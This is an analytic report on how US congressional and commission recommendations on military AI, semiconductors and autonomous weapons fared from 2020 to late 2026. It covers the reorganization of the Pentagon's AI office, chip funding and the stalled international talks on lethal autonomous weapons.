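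The AI Commission did not get everything it wanted either. Schmidt and colleagues had objected in their statement that the House version of the steering committee left out the intelligence agencies, even though the committee's main purpose was to connect those agencies' knowledge of foreign technology with the Pentagon's spending. Congress kept the agencies out and made the committee optional. It also did not include a tax credit for semiconductor research that the commissioners had supported.

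The commissioners were more successful with the research resource. Companies owned most of the computing power and large datasets that AI research required, and the commissioners feared that a growing gap between "haves" and "have nots" would weaken research and teaching at universities. The law ordered a plan for sharing computing power and data, which was as much as the House bill had offered.

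Congress adopted more than two dozen of the Solarium Commission's recommendations, including a joint planning office at CISA. But lawmakers weakened its proposals on defense contractors, telling the Pentagon to assess the proposed programs for sharing intelligence and searching networks before deciding whether to set them up. They also did not create the new cybersecurity committees the commission had proposed, which would have taken power from existing ones.

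President Trump vetoed the act on December 23. He objected because it called for renaming military bases, limited troop withdrawals from abroad and left in place a law that protects websites from lawsuits over what users post. His objections did not concern the AI and cyber provisions. Congress overrode the veto by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, and the act became law on January 1, 2021. It is named after Mac Thornberry, one of the two committee leaders who had set up the task force.

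### Old weapons and autonomous ones

All of these groups could support more research or better coordination without giving anything up. They agreed much less about retiring legacy platforms, older weapons systems that are costly to keep in service. The Future of Defense Task Force warned that such systems would still make up 70 percent of the military's equipment in 2030. It asked Congress to commission studies of weapons, bases and the structure of the armed forces from GAO and the RAND Corporation, a research organization. A panel drawn from Congress, the Pentagon and industry would then recommend what to retire.

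The task force's recommendation named no weapons to give up. The panel it proposed would also have included people with strong reasons to protect existing programs, such as lawmakers with bases in their districts and companies that maintained the equipment. The Solarium Commission addressed legacy platforms only by asking the Pentagon to check them for cyber weaknesses, a step that could make them more expensive to keep.

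In the same NDAA, Congress let the Air Force retire 17 B-1 bombers but blocked its plan to retire some of its A-10 attack aircraft. The Future of Defense Task Force noted that the Pentagon wanted budget increases of 3 to 5 percent a year and that critics thought more money would let it avoid hard choices, but did not take a side. A week later, the China Task Force endorsed that rate of growth. Its members included Jim Banks, who had co-chaired the Future of Defense Task Force.

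There was no agreement on limiting lethal autonomous weapons either. The task force had left the question open. In their September testimony, the AI commissioners argued again that military AI could protect troops and civilians. They also proposed that agencies assess whether they had enough ethical, legal and technical expertise to buy and use AI. Congress required such an assessment from the Pentagon in section 235, which covers how the department acquires AI and does not restrict any weapon. The clearest dissent came from foreign countries that wanted a ban. All eight members of the task force signed its report.

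### The same people on several panels

The number of panels makes the consensus look broader than it was, because several legislators served on more than one or helped to write the law that followed:

- James Langevin, who sat on the Solarium Commission and chaired the subcommittee that heard the AI commissioners, introduced the Solarium Commission's supply chain paper at a public event in December 2020, as recorded in the AUWCL Tech, Law and Security Program's *Building a Trusted Supply Chain*.
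- Mike Gallagher co-chaired the Solarium Commission and served on the China Task Force.
- Elise Stefanik, the senior Republican on Langevin's subcommittee, had sponsored the bill to create the AI Commission. She served on the China Task Force and the House Intelligence Committee.
- McCaul, who chaired the China Task Force, had introduced the CHIPS for America Act in the House.

These connections help explain how proposals became law so quickly. The AI commissioners thanked Langevin and Stefanik for advancing their recommendations, particularly those on an AI-ready workforce. But the support of McCaul's panel for his own bill added little independent evidence that the bill was wise. The groups also worked in the same year and shared a central concern with China, and some relied on the same publications.

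All three panels concluded that the market alone would not give the United States reliable suppliers. Their agreement carries more weight because they reached it for different reasons. The AI Commission was thinking of computing power, the task force was thinking of the pandemic, and the Solarium Commission was concerned that subsidized Chinese companies would dominate communications equipment.

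## What became of the recommendations, 2021 to December 2026

The AI Commission published its final report in March 2021, two months after the NDAA for 2021 became law. The commissioners voted to approve the 756-page report. VentureBeat reported that perceived conflicts of interest led Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft to abstain on two chapters, one on the Pentagon's foundations for AI and the other on federal research. It mentioned no abstention by Safra Catz of Oracle or Andrew Jassy of Amazon, whose companies also sold cloud computing.

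### The final report and the task force's two ideas

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote that "no comfortable historical reference" captured what AI would do to national security. The commissioners rejected comparisons with a stealth bomber, the race to the moon and even electricity, which they had used themselves in 2019. They saw AI as a set of technologies with uses in every field. That view undercuts the task force's choice of the Manhattan Project as a model, since that project had a single product and a clear end.

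On rivalry with China, however, the commissioners had moved closer to the task force's view. They now wrote that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and that advances in AI "build on themselves" and bring "significant first-mover advantages". This is a weaker claim than the task force's, which described a "perhaps insurmountable" lead without citing a source, but it would have given the task force something to cite.

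The commission set a 2025 deadline for the whole Pentagon to become "AI-ready", a term the task force had applied to individual weapons programs without defining it. The commission said this would require shared digital infrastructure, a trained workforce, faster purchasing and budgeting, performance goals, and a common design for the networks that link the armed services. It also wanted the Pentagon to give up systems "ill-equipped for AI-enabled warfare", though its summary named none. It considered the shortage of technical staff the greatest obstacle. In December 2023 GAO found that the Pentagon had still not formally defined its AI workforce and so could not work out how many more people it needed.

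The commissioners had reached no common view on autonomous weapons in 2019, but they settled the question in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's final report. They judged that properly designed and tested weapons could comply with the laws of war if a human commander or operator authorized their use. Once a person had approved an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon could complete the remaining steps alone. A weapon operating for a long time in a city might need fresh approval more often than one under water. The commissioners opposed requiring approval for every step, because commanders might then turn to unguided weapons that would do more damage.

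They rejected a global ban for three reasons:

- Governments had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition.
- Nobody could verify compliance without short-notice access to the code inside other countries' weapons, which few governments would allow.
- Russia and China would probably make empty promises, so a ban would mainly restrain countries that obey international law.

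The task force had not proposed a ban, but the second and third objections apply equally to any binding limits in its global treaty. The commissioners left room for other agreements, and for rules on specific technologies once governments could verify them. They also made an exception to their own argument by calling for the United States, Russia and China to promise that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, though they conceded that nobody could verify this either. They reasoned that each country would have less cause to automate its arsenal if it believed the others had not. The same reasoning could support a voluntary limit on some conventional weapons, although in that case the United States would be giving up something it wanted.

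Many in the arms control community disputed the commissioners' first premise because they doubted that fully autonomous weapons could be trusted to follow the laws of war at all, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. Surveillance was the task force's main reason for wanting a treaty, but the commissioners relied on domestic oversight and public reporting to address it. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union told VentureBeat that the commissioners should have insisted on civil rights protections before agencies deployed AI systems.

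### From the JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

The AI Commission wanted the Pentagon's AI chief to answer to the department's top leaders. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which started out under the chief information officer, had orders to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks replaced the center with the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who reported directly to her and was also responsible for data and digital services.

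That direct line lasted less than four years. On August 14, 2025, her successor, Steve Feinberg, placed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) under the under secretary for research and engineering. Feinberg wanted one official to oversee research, engineering and deployment, and the office's *CDAO Re-alignment to USD(R&E) Accelerates AI Transformation at DoD* (2025) said the move would speed up adoption. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called it "an effective demotion". It quoted Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, who had apparently briefed the task force on military AI. He thought the armed services would conclude that AI was no longer a priority.

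Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy, disagreed, saying in the Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the new structure let the office "move much more quickly". Both men had a stake in the question, Mapes because his superiors had chosen the arrangement and Shanahan because he had built the office that lost its rank. The best independent evidence comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys from commercial technology firms. Senior officials reportedly found that answering to the same under secretary had "impeded its influence", and in the NDAA for 2024 Congress ordered the unit's director to report directly to the secretary. Congress could order the same for the head of the AI office.

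In January 2026 the Pentagon went further in the direction Feinberg had chosen, grouping the CDAO, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Strategic Capabilities Office and several other bodies under Under Secretary Emil Michael. It also named Cameron Stanley to run the CDAO, according to *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. The AI Commission had cited the Strategic Capabilities Office in 2020 as proof that a direct line to the deputy secretary worked. The office's director was now no longer a separate principal adviser, though MeriTalk reported that the directors of that office and of the Defense Innovation Unit would still work directly with the secretary and deputy secretary.

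In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents and job titles. On November 13 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, with a mission of building an "SI-First" military, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). ("Department of War" has been a secondary title for the Defense Department since September 2025.) The order did not change any law, and the new name does not mean the Pentagon has built the superhuman systems that researchers usually call superintelligence.

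The office also removed information from its public website. Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that by November 24 the site listed only Stanley and Mapes. Six years after the AI Commission asked for a more powerful AI director, the public could no longer tell who held most of the senior posts below the director. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, software built by Palantir that commanders use to combine intelligence and direct operations. Savan Kong, formerly the department's chief experience officer, said that new teams often reorganize, but that the leadership of a program like Maven "isn't a minor detail".

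### No general rule for weapons programs

No rule today appears to require every major defense acquisition program to consider an AI or autonomous alternative. The Pentagon would have struggled to apply such a rule at first. In June 2023, GAO reported in *DOD Needs Department-Wide Guidance to Inform Acquisitions* that the department had issued no common guidance for buying AI, so program managers would have had no shared standard for comparing an autonomous system with a crewed one.

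Pentagon leaders have instead promoted particular projects. Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 has seven "Pace-Setting Projects", which the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering grouped under warfighting, intelligence and internal operations. They include swarms of AI-powered weapons, software agents for managing battles, and a program to turn technical intelligence into weapons in "hours, not years". Another project gives all personnel access to commercial models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. This approach can deliver tools faster than a purchasing rule, but it does not require the managers of an expensive ship or aircraft to justify their choice.

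Congress has paid more attention to how autonomous weapons should work than to when the Pentagon should buy them. On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft NDAA for 2027 that urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI while writing new safeguards into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) listed the main ones:

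- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, and take manual control if it fails.
- Systems must keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets.
- The Pentagon must test systems under realistic conditions and keep a database of failures and near misses.
- AI may not make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft would legally define "appropriate levels of human judgment", a Pentagon phrase that the task force had found open to broad interpretation. The draft is weak on enforcement because the Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the weapons work, and the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee also recommended a new command for robotics and autonomous systems.

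Most of this text came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Elissa Slotkin, a task force member who is now a senator, introduced a separate proposal. It used domestic law to address the same danger that had led the task force to propose a treaty. The Arms Control Association found the committee's version less specific about protecting Americans from surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals.

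None of this was law by mid-October. The full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's version was still the committee draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The previous year's act, the NDAA for 2026, had required the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the most advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. In 2020 the AI Commission had asked for a steering committee on emerging technology, but it had deliberately left general intelligence out of its work.

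A lack of money has not been the main constraint. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended $1.07 trillion, which it called the largest annual discretionary defense budget in U.S. history, adjusted for inflation. But the committee still complained of the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon bought innovative technology, much as the task force had in 2020.

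### Billions for chips, a pilot for research

In its final report, the AI Commission asked Congress to keep doubling federal spending on AI research outside defense until it reached $32 billion a year in 2026, up from the $2 billion the Commission had sought for 2021. It also called again for a national research infrastructure that would give academics access to cloud computing, training data and test sites.

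The planners Congress appointed in the NDAA for 2021 finished their design for that resource in January 2023 and estimated its cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later. The pilot relied partly on donations from industry, including $30 million in computing and software from the chipmaker Nvidia. It gave researchers access to equipment they could not have afforded, but it was far smaller than the planned resource and depended on some of the companies whose dominance the commissioners had wanted to offset.

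The semiconductor recommendations fared much better. Congress had authorized grants in the NDAA for 2021 without funding them. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion, about twenty times the planners' estimate for the research resource, and added a 25 percent tax credit for building chip plants. In September 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make secure chips for defense, a need the AI Commission had raised in March 2020. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's remaining awards into a government stake of about 10 percent in the company.

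The commissioners had also set the goal of staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, which was harder than building plants. Robert Work named hardware as one of the report's four pillars, along with leadership, talent and investment, according to FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*. Export controls became the other half of this policy. Jim Banks, the task force's Republican co-chair and a senator since January 2025, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before selling advanced AI chips to China. The Senate included it in its version of the NDAA for 2026, but negotiators dropped it from the final law.

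### The Manhattan Project returns

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence its first recommendation, reviving a comparison that the AI Commission had rejected. It wanted Congress to give the executive branch authority for long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon to give AI equipment its highest priority rating for supplies.

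The task force wanted the military to adopt existing AI faster and proposed purchasing reforms, while the 2024 commissioners wanted to create a technology that did not yet exist and proposed money and contracts to develop it. Jacob Helberg, one of those commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance of power.

The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commissioners had offered little evidence that China was racing toward general intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the AI Commission's former chair, raised another objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), written with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They expected China to sabotage an American project to build a decisive advantage, and thought that the threat of sabotage on both sides could deter every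 country from trying. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubted that such deterrence would be reliable.

That reply weakens Schmidt's alternative more than it helps the original proposal. If sabotage would not work, a national project would be safer for the United States, but it would also be harder for the United States to stop China. The case for a national project would still require evidence that government direction could improve on what private companies were already doing.

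In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy would apply AI to scientific research using its laboratories' data and supercomputers. The order described the effort as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Because its purpose is scientific discovery, it is closer to the AI Commission's proposed shared research infrastructure than to a crash program for general intelligence.

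### Agreements in place of a global treaty

The task force wanted a treaty covering both civilian and military AI, but none exists. The closest in form is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. The convention addresses privacy, accountability and transparency, and countries outside Europe may join. But it excludes national defense, and China has no part in it, so it covers neither the weapons nor the foreign surveillance that worried the task force.

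Governments have mostly made political promises on military AI. In 2023 the United States started a nonbinding declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than fifty countries have endorsed. The AI Commission's nuclear proposal had more success. The Pentagon affirmed human control over nuclear decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and in November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though Russia did not join them.

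The talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Any one of them can block a decision. By November 2025, 46 countries thought an existing draft was good enough to begin negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?*. Government experts had ten more days of meetings in 2026 to draft elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. Their chair told a United Nations meeting that the experts adopted their report by consensus on September 4.

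A week-long conference in Geneva in November failed to turn that work into treaty negotiations, which Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed starting. The delegates instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), and activists also blamed the United States for weakening the text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the outcome a "significant achievement".

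The AI Commission had advised the United States to oppose a ban, and American policy still fits that advice. ABC News reported that the United States, like Russia, wants fewer limits on developing such weapons. The Trump administration has rejected global governance of AI more broadly. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Michael Waltz, who had signed the task force's call for a global treaty, had just become the US ambassador to the United Nations.

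Britain proposed another route on November 30, 2026. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. China, Russia and the United States all belong to the G20, so the plan has a wider reach than the European convention. The compact's subjects overlap with the accountability and transparency in the task force's treaty. It is still a proposal, and Britain would need agreement from governments that have just declined to negotiate binding rules on weapons.
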